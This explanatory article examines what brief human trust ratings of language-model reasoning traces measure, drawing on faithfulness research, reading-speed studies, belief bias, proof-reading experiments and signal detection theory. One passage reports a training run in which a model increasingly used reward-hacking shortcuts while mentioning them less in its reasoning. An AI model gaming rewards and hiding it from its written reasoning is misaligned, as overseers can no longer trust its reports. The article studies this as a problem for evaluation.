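# Quick human trust ratings of model-written reasoning: what they measure and what they miss

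## What is a quick trust rating, and what might it measure?

A quick trust rating records how much a person trusts a piece of machine-written reasoning after a short look at it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out a series of steps before or alongside an answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. To find out whether people believe it, they show readers a question and a trace, start a timer, and ask them to choose "trust" or "don't trust", or to give a number on a scale. Then they report the share who chose "trust", or the average score.

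Some researchers give raters 20 or 30 seconds, others allow 3 or 10 minutes, and some set no limit. Adults read ordinary English at roughly 240 words a minute, so in 30 seconds a rater can read about 120 words, or one short paragraph, with no time left to check anything in it. In ten minutes, the same rater could work through the paragraph with pencil and paper.

The question varies too. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 online workers one trace, in which a model judged whether the behaviour in a pictured scene was morally acceptable. Each worker then answered three questions. "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" is about the text. "How much do you agree with the model's final judgment?" is about the verdict, and someone could answer it without reading the text. "Would you trust the system to make similar judgments?" is the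 only one that uses the word "trust", and it is about judgements the worker has not seen. Many trust ratings come from a single question, so each reader has to decide which of these things it means.

### Plausible, correct, sound

Four properties of a trace are easy to run together, and a small sum separates most of them. A shop sells a coat for 100. It cuts the price by 20%, and later raises the new price by 20%. What does the coat cost now? Here is a fluent solution:

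> The sale took 20% off the price, and the later rise put 20% back on. The two changes are equal and opposite, so they cancel, and the coat costs 100 again.

The coat costs 96. The cut lowers the price from 100 to 80, and the rise then adds 20% of 80, which is 16. In general, cutting a price by a fraction x and then raising it by the same fraction multiplies it by (1 − x)(1 + x) = 1 − x², which is 0.96 when x = 0.2.

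Plausibility is how sound a piece of reasoning seems to a reader, and the coat solution is very plausible. Correctness is whether the final answer is right, and the solution's answer, 100, is wrong. Soundness of the steps is whether each step is true and follows from what came before. The solution's first two sentences pass this test on a generous reading, but the third fails because the two 20% changes apply to different amounts.

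If the question is properly understood and every step from it to the answer is sound, the answer is correct. Unsound steps can also lead to a correct answer. Reasoning can seem plausible even if its steps are unsound or its answer is wrong.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | Sound steps: "20% off 100 leaves 80. 20% of 80 is 16. 80 + 16 = 96." Bad steps: "A cut and a rise of the same percentage always lose 4%, so the price is 96." | "The two changes are equal and opposite, so they cancel, and the price is 100." |
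| **Implausible** | Sound steps: "The order makes no difference, so raise the price first, to 120. 20% of 120 is 24. 120 − 24 = 96." | "20% and 20% make 40%. 100 less 40% is 60." |

The "always lose 4%" rule is false. It works for a cut and a rise of 20%, but with 10% changes the price falls by 1%, and with 50% changes it falls by 25%. The trace that raises the price first is arithmetically correct, but a hurried reader may well take it for a misreading of the question.

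A trace's column in the table is fixed, but its row can change, because plausibility depends on the reader and the time they have as well as on the text. A bookkeeper would probably move the "cancel" trace down a row at a glance, and anyone else might do the same with another minute.

Ratings of the trace with the false rule are also hard to score fairly. A researcher with only an answer key would count a reader who trusts the trace as right, because 96 is the correct answer, and a reader who spots the false rule and rejects the trace as wrong, even though the second reader read more carefully. To score both fairly, the researcher also needs ground truth for the steps, meaning an independent record of which steps contain errors.

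### Faithful

Faithfulness is whether the written reasoning reflects how the model actually reached its answer. The table leaves it out because readers can't determine it from the trace alone. If someone had left an answer key in the model's instructions, and the model took 96 from there and then wrote out the calculation through 80, the trace would be plausible, sound and correct, but unfaithful. The "cancel" trace could be faithful if the model did reach 100 by treating the two changes as opposites.

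The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness in its present form goes back to Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They credit earlier writers with the terms and complain that researchers kept mixing them up. One of their examples is a system with a separate component that writes explanations and is trained on human-written ones. It learns to produce what people find convincing, but nothing ties its output to how the system decided. They worry most about cases like a judge reading a forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the forecast. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) says that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful.

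Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement. People cannot see the model's process, and if they could, they would not need the explanation. They can judge only plausibility. If that is right, no trust rating measures faithfulness, however much time the reader has.

Such ratings may still be useful. The same paper describes a thought experiment about a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users prefer the nicer-looking highlights and so make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg meant this as a warning against inferring faithfulness from users' success. But it also shows that judging plausibility can help separate right answers from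 wrong ones when plausibility happens to correlate with correctness. Only experiments can show how strongly the two correlate for real traces and real readers.

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, applied the distinction to language models that explain their own answers. They count an explanation as plausible if it is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding", and as faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. In one of their examples, a model decides whether a sentence about the footballer David Silva taking a throw-in is plausible. The model first picked (B), "plausible", and explained that throw-ins are a common part of football. When the options were swapped, it picked (B) again, which now stood for "implausible", and explained that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws. A reader who knew little about football could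 accept either explanation. The reader would have to see both to learn that the order of the options changed the answer, because neither explanation mentions it.

Tests of faithfulness therefore tend to alter the model's input or reasoning instead of asking readers. Besides swapping options, Agarwal and colleagues describe cutting a trace short or planting mistakes in it to see whether the final answer changes. If it stays the same, the model had probably settled on it before writing the steps. These methods are indirect. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models, so measuring faithfulness remains an open problem.

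*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) uses an analogy to explain why a model might write out a valid argument that isn't the one it used. A person has to solve a problem on a whiteboard, but loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word per round. That person would write down intermediate results, perhaps in a private code, and skip much of the working in between, so an onlooker might misread the board. A language model is in a similar position because it produces text one small piece at a time and carries nothing forward except the text so far. That text has to be useful for the next round of computation, but it doesn't have to describe the previous one.

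Levy and colleagues conclude flatly that reasoning traces are not faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier argued that every explanation simplifies and so loses something, and that faithfulness should therefore be judged by degree rather than as all or nothing. Judging by degree seems better. The whiteboard analogy shows how a gap can arise, but not how large it is in a given trace.

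In October 2026, Google gave an example in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which analyzes a small training run that was not part of any released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's safety work on the new model, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the key figures from the analysis. The figures concern reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in training through a shortcut that its developers did not intend. The training in this run also put pressure on the written reasoning. Over the run, wording related to shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning traces, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions held roughly steady in a comparable run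 without that pressure, which suggests that the pressure caused the change. This was one small run, and it did not test readers directly, but someone reading the later traces would have found fewer warning signs even as shortcuts apparently became more frequent.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on how people work with machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is a behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake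 and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Lee and See place trust and reliance in a sequence in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Other factors affect every step. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may decide that doing so isn't worth the effort. Workload and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand also matter. Because trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, experiments are needed to test how well a stated rating predicts what people go on to do.

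Another widely used definition, from the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, treats trust as an intention, a willingness to be vulnerable to what someone else does. In *Trust Us*, a paper that compares the two definitions, trust as an intention results from people weighing trust as an attitude against the risk they perceive. A reader might think equally well of the coat solution when filling in a survey and when repricing a thousand coats, but be willing to act on it only in the survey.

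Trustworthiness is a property of the system, not of the person judging it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) defines it relative to a "contract", which is a stated expectation of the model, such as giving correct answers. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of fulfilling it. People can trust a model that isn't trustworthy and distrust one that is. They can also trust a good model for a bad reason, such as an expensive-looking interface. The paper calls trust warranted only when trustworthiness causes it, and proposes testing this by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring again. If trust doesn't change, something else was causing it. A similar test for a single trace would replace the calculation through 80 with the "cancel" solution and check whether the ratings drop.

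Jacovi and Miller also object to many rating studies because, by their definition, trust requires perceived risk. They argue that experiments asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task "evaluate neither trust nor trustworthiness". They checked seven datasets commonly used to study explanations, asking whether each task takes a person real effort and whether a mistake would hurt anyone. Two or three passed. A task that gives a paid rater 30 seconds with a puzzle about a coat would fail both tests.

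This objection to the word "trust" is fair if one accepts the definition, but it gives less reason to doubt the data. People can report an expectation with nothing at stake, and several of the older definitions that Lee and See collected require only an expectation. The larger worry is probably effort, since a rater who loses nothing by being wrong has little reason to look past how the text reads.

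### What a "trust" verdict could express

A reader who presses "trust" might mean that the text reads well. This rating measures how plausible the text seems, which only the reader can judge. The reader might instead mean that the steps are valid. Readers can be wrong about this, and a researcher needs a record of where the errors are to find out. The reader might also mean that the answer is right, which someone who already knows the coat costs 96 can decide without looking at any of the steps. Or the reader might mean "I would act on it", in which case the rating depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

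The trace with the false 4% rule shows how these meanings differ. It reads well and its answer is right, but its one step is false. A shopkeeper could safely rely on it for this coat, but would get the next coat's price badly wrong if that price fell by half and then rose by half.

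## How do people judge an argument they have only seconds to read?

A rater with 30 seconds cannot finish reading a 300-word solution, so they have to judge it from part of the text. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), which pools 190 studies with 18,573 participants, estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. The average reader would therefore need 76 seconds to read the whole solution, and someone at the fast end of that range would need a minute.

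Finishing in 30 seconds would mean reading 600 words a minute. Brysbaert discusses an older theory by the reading researcher Carver that people switch between set reading speeds, including 450 words a minute to skim for ideas and 650 to scan for a particular word. Brysbaert finds no evidence for most of these set speeds, but accepts that scanning differs from reading. A rater going at 600 words a minute is closer to searching the page than to following an argument.

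Reading the question also takes time. If the question is 50 words long, the average reader spends 13 of the 30 seconds on it and then reads about 70 words of the solution, less than a quarter of it.

All this assumes ordinary reading, and looking for errors is probably slower. Brysbaert describes two old speed tests in which students read college-level paragraphs and marked a word that didn't fit. They read 212 words a minute on one test and between 130 and 154 on the other. Some of the slowness came from the harder text, since students read about 309 words a minute on an easier test of the same kind. At the college-level rates, 300 words take between 85 seconds and 2 minutes 18 seconds. A wrong step is much harder to find than a word that doesn't fit, because it may look normal until someone redoes the calculation.

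A 30-second limit leaves time to check a short trace. The "cancel" solution to the coat problem has 31 words, so an average reader finishes it in 8 seconds and has 22 left to try the numbers. The same limit is too short to read a longer trace even once. A researcher who applies it to traces of mixed lengths therefore combines two kinds of judgement, some from readers who had time to check the reasoning and others from readers who didn't have time to finish it.

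### Ease of reading

Readers who can't check a claim may judge it partly by how easy the text is to take in. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested this by showing 229 undergraduates 32 statements like "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which were easy to see, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearly visible ones significantly more often.

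The colour of the letters has no bearing on where Osorno is, so the students must have treated ease of reading as evidence. Psychologists call this ease fluency. The effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation (d = 0.13). Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and its effect is larger, averaging d = 0.49 across the 70 studies that Dechêne and colleagues pooled.

People can also learn to associate ease of reading with falsehood. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, trained participants to do this. The link between ease and truth was harder to reverse when the training used repeated statements than when it used colour contrast. People often misled by smooth chatbot answers might learn to distrust smoothness, but that is a guess from a laboratory task with short statements.

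The colour experiment is only an analogy for model-written reasoning. Its statements were one line long and contained no argument, while a reasoning trace normally appears in a single colour and is easy to read because of its wording, layout and familiar ideas. Ease of reading, like plausibility in general, helps a reader judge an argument only when it goes along with soundness, and a language model can make a false step as easy to read as a true one.

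Using a hard-to-read typeface to slow raters down doesn't look like a dependable way to improve their judgments. Alter and colleagues had reported that people reasoned more accurately when the problems were hard to read, but *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* (2013) describes trouble reproducing that result on a variety of reasoning tasks. It also rejects the reply that its tests rested on a misunderstanding of what accuracy meant.

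### Believable conclusions

A reader can also skip to the conclusion and judge whether it sounds right. *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) uses this example: all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow. Dogs need water too, and the same reasoning would make them flowers. Many people accept the argument about roses anyway. This is belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable.

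*The Effects of Logical Status and Believability on Accuracy in Evaluation Tasks* gives results for all four combinations of valid or invalid logic with a believable or unbelievable conclusion. It lists the share of people who answered correctly. Turned into the share who accepted each argument, the figures are:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid argument** | 96% | 66% |
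| **Invalid argument** | 66% | 46% |

People accepted 81% of valid arguments and 56% of invalid ones, averaged across believable and unbelievable conclusions. They also accepted 81% of arguments with believable conclusions and 56% of those with unbelievable ones, averaged across valid and invalid arguments. Believability therefore affected acceptance as much as validity did, by 25 percentage points, even though the task was only to judge validity. Accuracy scores barely show this effect. People judged 65% of the believable arguments and 60% of the unbelievable ones correctly, because a believable conclusion made them more likely to accept valid and invalid arguments alike, which raised their accuracy on the valid ones and lowered it on the invalid ones.

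Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005) compared people who had 10 seconds to judge each argument with people under standard conditions. The time limit substantially increased belief bias and reduced the number of logically correct decisions. They had predicted this from the theory that a fast process responds to believability while a slower one works out the logic, so hurrying people mostly impairs the slower one. There is a statistical dispute over whether belief makes people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones or just more willing to accept arguments. Trippas, Handley and Verde contribute an experiment with time pressure to this dispute in *The SDT model of belief bias*.

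The ten-second limit was not very harsh, because an argument of this kind has perhaps 15 words and takes about 4 seconds to read, which leaves 6 for thinking. A rater who has 30 seconds for a 300-word trace can't finish reading it even once, and so should be more tempted to look at the answer and work backwards.

This finding probably applies to traces better than the one about colour does, since a trace is also an argument with a conclusion. It should matter most when readers already have an opinion about the answer. Everybody has views on the moral verdicts that Park and colleagues showed to their online workers, and plenty of people would expect the coat to cost 100. If the answer is the 14th term of an unfamiliar sequence, readers have no prior belief about it and would have to judge by whether the individual steps sound right.

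### First answers and second thoughts

In a common version of the theory behind the 10-second experiment, intuition proposes an answer and deliberation sometimes corrects it. If so, people who get a tricky problem right should usually have started with a wrong answer. Bago and De Neys tested this with the two-response method. Participants give the first answer that comes to mind, as quickly as they can, then see the problem again and take as long as they like to give a final answer.

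They ran four online experiments with 419 people in total. Half of the problems were short arguments like the one about roses. The others were about probabilities. A typical one might describe a group of 995 accountants and 5 clowns, say that a person picked at random from it is funny, and ask whether that person is more likely to be an accountant or a clown. The answer is an accountant, because the group has so many more of them, but the stereotype of the funny clown makes the wrong answer tempting. Each person also got problems in which the tempting answer was correct.

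In the first experiment, Bago and De Neys just told people to be quick. In the second, they gave people 3 seconds for the first answer. They chose that limit by timing another 52 people who only had to read the problems and click on something, which took 2.9 seconds on average for one type of problem and 2.6 for the other. In the third experiment, participants had to remember a pattern of four dots while giving the first answer, to take up mental resources needed for deliberation. The fourth combined the deadline with the memory task, and participants also had to do the memory task while giving the final answer.

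On the problems where the tempting answer was wrong, the averages across the experiments were:

| First answer, then final answer | Probability problems | Short arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Most correct final answers had been correct from the start. This was true of 75% of the correct final answers to the probability problems and 88% of those to the short arguments. The deadline and the dots did not reduce the share of people who were right both times. So a first impression can be correct, and this result is evidence against dismissing all quick ratings as noise.

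The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, discusses two objections. Participants may have been guessing, or the experiments may not have fully prevented deliberation. Guessing would not easily explain the results for problems where the tempting answer was correct. People were right both times on 91% of those probability problems and 73% of those short arguments, whereas guessers would have done equally badly on every kind of problem. The second objection is harder to rule out because the opening lines of each problem were on the screen for about 4 seconds before the 3-second clock started, and some people may have begun reasoning then.

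A quick sense of validity may partly be a response to how sentences look. One piece of evidence for such a sense is that people like the conclusions of valid arguments better than those of invalid ones, even when nobody has asked them about logic. *Are logical intuitions only make believe* (2022) points out that the invalid conclusions in an influential earlier experiment had a distinctive pattern of surface features. They were also all impossible given the premises, whereas an invalid conclusion can be merely unproven, like the one about roses. People may therefore have been reacting to the surface features, which would have looked like sensitivity to logic in that experiment but wouldn't help them judge arguments where those features didn't match validity.

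### Agreement without accuracy

People usually kept their first answer, even when it was wrong. First and final answers matched on 87% of the tricky probability problems and 90% of the tricky short arguments, but the final answers were right only 40% and 48% of the time. The high match rates therefore don't show that a few seconds are enough. People were about as confident when both answers were wrong as when both were right, and less confident when they changed their minds.

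What agreement does establish can be worked out exactly. Let A be the share of problems on which the quick and slow answers match. The two sets of answers can differ in accuracy only through the problems on which people switched, which make up 1 − A of the total. So

|quick accuracy − slow accuracy| ≤ 1 − A.

If hurried and unhurried readers agree 90% of the time, their accuracy differs by at most 10 percentage points. The differences in the experiments were smaller because some readers switched from right answers to wrong ones when they had more time. Extra time raised accuracy by about 7 points on the probability problems and about 2 on the short arguments. Agreement alone doesn't show that hurried readers are accurate. With 90% agreement, they are right at least 85% of the time if unhurried readers are right 95% of the time, but at most 50% if unhurried readers are right only 40% of the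 time.

In a familiar study of faces, Willis and Todorov (2006) found that people's judgements of how trustworthy a face looked after 100 milliseconds correlated with judgements made without a time limit. This shows only that the first impression lasts. Testing its accuracy would require finding out how the people in the photographs behave.

The inequality applies to trust ratings unchanged, as long as both groups of ratings are yes or no and the researcher scores them against the same ground truth. The encouraging result about first answers doesn't transfer as easily. Bago and De Neys set their deadline at the time it takes to read the problem, so nearly everyone had read all of it before answering. With a long trace and a short time limit, the flawed step may be in a part the rater never reached, where their intuition can't respond to it.

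### How people read a proof

A mathematical proof is much closer to a reasoning trace than a three-line argument is. It's a series of written steps, often with gaps, and the reader has to fill those gaps and accept or reject the whole proof. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) recorded the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they read six short proofs. Participants had no time limit and judged each proof "valid" or "invalid".

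Three of the proofs contained clear mistakes. One was meant to show that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is too. It starts from the assumption that n² is a multiple of 3, but its next line is n = 3m, which is what it was meant to prove. The algebra after that is tidy. All 12 mathematicians rejected the proof, but 11 of the 18 undergraduates accepted it.

Another flawed proof, nine lines long, relies on the claim that every number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. This is false for 9, which leaves remainder 1 but whose only prime factor, 3, leaves remainder 3. The error isn't apparent from the wording of the line, so a reader has to stop and try some numbers. Again every mathematician rejected the proof, while 8 of the undergraduates accepted it.

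The mathematicians made 36 judgements of the three flawed proofs and got all of them right. The undergraduates accepted a flawed proof in 28 of 54 judgements (52%), about the rate expected from guessing.

Going by recorded viewing times, the undergraduates spent just under two minutes on each proof and the mathematicians a little over two, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the proofs would take less than half a minute to read as ordinary prose. So the mathematicians' careful checking took several times as long as reading, and spending about as long helped the undergraduates little.

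The eye movements suggest that the undergraduates paid less attention to how one line follows from another. They spent 55% of their viewing time on formulae, against 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the undergraduates, and most of the extra movements went back and forth between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock thought that the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reason why one line follows from another. They tested this on the nine-line proof by counting how often a reader looked from a line to the one before it and back. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times where a step needed justification than where it didn't, compared with 5.0 more times for undergraduates.

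An eye-tracker shows where people look but not why, so the explanation remains a hypothesis, though the pattern fits it well. If it is right, checking an argument mostly means thinking about things that aren't on the page, and a rater who reads every word of a trace once at normal speed has done almost none of that.

The experts agreed much less about the other three proofs, whose validity was debatable, splitting 7 to 5, 5 to 7 and 6 to 6. Earlier researchers had presented the first of these as a genuine proof, but 5 of the 12 mathematicians rejected it. One complained that the ingredients were there but in the wrong order. Another thought that a different proof was probably valid but had a lot of hidden assumptions. Such disagreement is a problem for anyone who wants to use expert judgments as the ground truth for a set of traces. Experts may agree about outright errors but disagree about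 how much a writer may leave out, and a model's reasoning can be debatable in the same way.

Of all the evidence here, this applies best to model-written reasoning, but it only describes what checking involves when readers have time for it. The readers had no deadline, knew they were looking for mistakes and had studied the subject. Most raters of reasoning traces lack at least one of those advantages, so those raters probably wouldn't do better in 30 seconds than the undergraduates did in two minutes. Experiments that vary how long people have to judge factual claims or AI answers test the effect of time directly.

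### Do experts skim?

Perhaps an expert can get the gist of an argument at a glance and judge it from that. Mathematicians often describe something similar. Keith Weber interviewed eight of them about how they check proofs, and many said they first read quickly through the whole proof to get its overall structure. For *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Mejía-Ramos and Weber (2014) surveyed 118 mathematicians at leading American departments, and 92% agreed that it was "not uncommon" for them to skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line.

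Inglis and Alcock found no sign in their eye-movement recordings that mathematicians skim a proof before reading it closely. A reader who skims first should reach the last line early, but the mathematicians first looked at it, on average, halfway through their reading time. One of them said afterwards that she usually scans a proof first, but her eye movements didn't match her description.

Weber and Mejía-Ramos objected that averages hide the variety among readers. They reanalysed the recordings one reading at a time and concluded that mathematicians often did skim. Inglis and Alcock (2013), in *Skimming*, answered that this analysis counted stray glances as skims. In one recording, a mathematician's eyes landed on the last line after 0.6% of the reading time and didn't return until 51%. A blink or a turn of the head can produce a data point like that. They estimated that even the quickest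 first read-through of that proof took around 30% of the total time, which is slow for a skim.

Both sides agreed that the proofs were short, and a reader may not need to skim half a page. So for *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, Inglis and Alcock (2018) asked ten mathematicians to bring a research paper they had been planning to read. The readings lasted between 17 and 65 minutes. A reading counted as a skim if the reader's attention reached the last third of the paper within the first third of the time, and none of the ten readings met this definition.

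Inglis and Alcock calculate that if 92% of mathematicians skim, the chance of finding no skimmers among ten is about one in a hundred billion. This overstates how unlikely the result is, because a person can truthfully call a habit "not uncommon" without doing it every time. If the 92% skim half the time, the chance of seeing no skimming in ten readings is 0.54¹⁰, or about 2 in 1,000. That is still unlikely, so either mathematicians skim less than they think or they mean something else by "skim". Inglis and Alcock suggest that a mathematician might regard the whole hour-long reading as a skim.

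Neither side's position offers much support for a 30-second verdict. The mathematicians who say they skim describe it as preparation for reading line by line, and the skim itself may not be quick. Many of them do take a shortcut by relying on other people. Weber and Mejía-Ramos (2011), in an earlier study also called *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, interviewed nine mathematicians and found that they sometimes accepted a proof on the authority of colleagues who had read it. Unlike a published proof, a trace that a model wrote a minute ago has had no such readers, so a rater who gives it the same credit is relying on the model's reputation.

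Mathematicians' accounts of how they read also differ from their eye movements, so raters who say they checked the steps may not have done so. Asking them to check may not help. In *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) gave experts and novices two sets of instructions, one to judge whether proofs were valid and the other to understand them. They found that the instructions made a negligible difference to how participants read.

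## How can telling good reasoning from bad be separated from a readiness to trust?

If a group of raters trusts 70% of the wrong solutions it sees, the raters may be unable to recognise mistakes, or they may be somewhat able to but press "trust" on nearly everything. That figure fits both explanations, and the remedy depends on which is right. Raters who miss mistakes need more time or expertise, while a warning may be enough for raters who trust too readily.

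Signal detection theory separates the two explanations. Psychologists first used it to study how people detect faint sounds and lights, but it works for any task with two kinds of item and two possible answers. Here the signal is sound reasoning. For simplicity, we assume that every solution is either sound throughout, with the right answer, or contains an error that makes its answer wrong. A trace like the one with the false 4% rule is neither, so a researcher would have to decide in advance how to classify it.

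### Two scores from two percentages

The calculation starts from H, the share of sound solutions that readers trust, and F, the share of wrong solutions that they trust. F is the false acceptance rate, and 1 − H is the false rejection rate.

The theory assumes that each solution gives the reader an impression of soundness, on a line from hopeless to convincing. Sound solutions tend to land higher than wrong ones, but impressions vary, so the impressions of each kind of solution form a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. The reader sets a threshold and trusts whatever lands above it. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves. Response bias, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the centres. Both are measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for the width of a bell curve.

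Nobody can observe the impressions directly, but we can calculate the distances between them from the percentages, using a function called z. For any percentage, z gives the point on a bell curve that has that percentage of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half the curve lies below the centre, so z(50%) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1.

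Now put the centre of the sound curve at d′/2 and the centre of the wrong curve at −d′/2. The share of each curve above the threshold gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting one equation from the other isolates d′, and adding them isolates c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

If d′ is 0, readers trust sound and wrong solutions equally often. A negative c means that they lean towards trusting, and a positive c means that they lean towards distrust. Here are two invented groups of readers:

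| | Trusting readers | Wary readers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound solutions trusted (H) | 90% | 60% |
| Wrong solutions trusted (F) | 70% | 31% |
| z(H) | 1.28 | 0.25 |
| z(F) | 0.52 | −0.50 |
| Discrimination (d′) | about 0.75 | about 0.75 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.90 | +0.12 |

The trusting readers and the wary readers are equally good at telling sound solutions from wrong ones. If a study reported only trust in wrong solutions, the trusting readers would look more than twice as gullible, but if it reported only trust in sound solutions, they would look like the better judges. Counting correct verdicts doesn't solve the problem either. With equal numbers of sound and wrong solutions, the trusting readers get 60% right and the wary readers 64.5%, even though both groups discriminate equally well.

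A d′ of 0.75 is not very good. If the theory's assumptions hold, readers with this score would pick the sound solution about 70% of the time when shown it beside a wrong one. When they judge solutions one at a time and half are wrong, they would be correct at most 65% of the time, whatever threshold they used.

### What a "trust" verdict is worth

People who rely on raters usually want to know how likely a solution is to be correct if a rater trusts it. That probability also depends on the base rate, the share of all solutions that are correct.

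If the trusting readers review 100 solutions, of which 90 are correct, they trust 81 of the correct ones and 7 of the 10 wrong ones. So 81 of the 88 solutions they trust are correct, or 92%, which is only two points better than accepting every solution. If the model's accuracy falls to 50% and the readers judge as before, they trust 45 correct solutions and 35 wrong ones, and a trusted solution is correct only 56% of the time.

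In the first case, the readers also make more mistakes than someone who accepts everything. They are right about 84 solutions (the 81 correct ones they trust and the 3 wrong ones they reject), while someone who accepts everything is right about 90. The readers accept 7 wrong solutions instead of 10, but they also reject 9 correct ones. Their judgments are better than accepting everything only if accepting a wrong solution is more than three times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

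When the wary readers trust a solution, it is correct 95% of the time in the first case and 66% in the second. These figures are higher than the trusting readers' only because the wary readers are choosier. When 90 of the 100 solutions are correct, they reject 36 of those 90.

So there is no universally right amount of trust. Under the theory, the threshold that minimises the total cost of errors is

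c = (1/d′) × ln[(share wrong × cost of a false acceptance) / (share correct × cost of a false rejection)],

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 90% of solutions correct and both errors equally costly, a reader with a d′ of 0.75 should set c at about −2.9, which means trusting practically everything. If a false acceptance is nine times as costly, the best c is 0. Many raters don't know how many of the solutions in front of them are wrong, so their c may partly reflect a guess about the base rate.

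### Is belief bias only a readiness to accept?

Separating d′ from c has changed how many psychologists think about belief bias. Many of them had concluded that people reason more accurately when a conclusion is unbelievable, perhaps because it makes them look harder for a flaw. In 2010, Dube, Rotello and Heit argued that believability mostly changes people's readiness to say "valid". Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The Neural Correlates of Belief Bias*, give the acceptance rates from one of their experiments, from which d′ and c follow:

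| Conclusion | Valid accepted (H) | Invalid accepted (F) | H − F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 86% | 61% | 25 points | 0.80 | −0.68 |
| Unbelievable | 68% | 32% | 36 points | 0.94 | 0.00 |

The traditional analysis compares the two values of H − F and finds an 11-point advantage for unbelievable conclusions. This treats ten percentage points as the same distance everywhere on the scale. On a bell curve, moving from 50% to 60% takes a quarter of a standard deviation, while moving from 89% to 99% takes more than one. On the d′ scale the advantage shrinks but doesn't vanish, and the big difference is in c. Dube and colleagues concluded that believability had no effect on discrimination only after they also used people's confidence ratings, which give more than one pair of percentages per condition.

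Another of their experiments used abstract arguments, whose conclusions were neither believable nor unbelievable. They told one group that 85% of the arguments were valid and another group that 15% were, but both groups got the same problems, half of them valid. The first group accepted 79% of the valid arguments and 67% of the invalid ones, while the second accepted 55% and 31%. H − F, the difference between these two rates, was therefore 12 points in the first group and 24 in the second. Beliefs about the base rate had produced the same pattern that psychologists had been attributing to the believability of conclusions.

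Rotello and Heit found a related mistake in brain research. Neuroscientists had compared arguments where belief and logic favour the same answer (valid and believable, or invalid and unbelievable) with arguments where they conflict. In the data above, people were right on 77% of the first kind and 53.5% of the second. Neuroscientists had attributed such gaps to a contest between belief and logic, and linked the right prefrontal cortex to resolving it. But some algebra, with B for believable and U for unbelievable, shows where the gap comes from:

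½(H_B + 1 − F_U) − ½(H_U + 1 − F_B) = ½(H_B + F_B) − ½(H_U + F_U)

The right-hand side is how often people called believable arguments "valid" minus how often they called unbelievable ones "valid". In the data, that is 73.5% − 50%, or 23.5 points, the whole gap. A researcher could make the same mistake with reasoning traces by comparing readers' accuracy on traces whose polish matches their soundness with their accuracy on traces whose polish doesn't. If readers are readier to trust polished text, accuracy will be lower on the mismatched traces, however well readers tell sound from unsound within each style.

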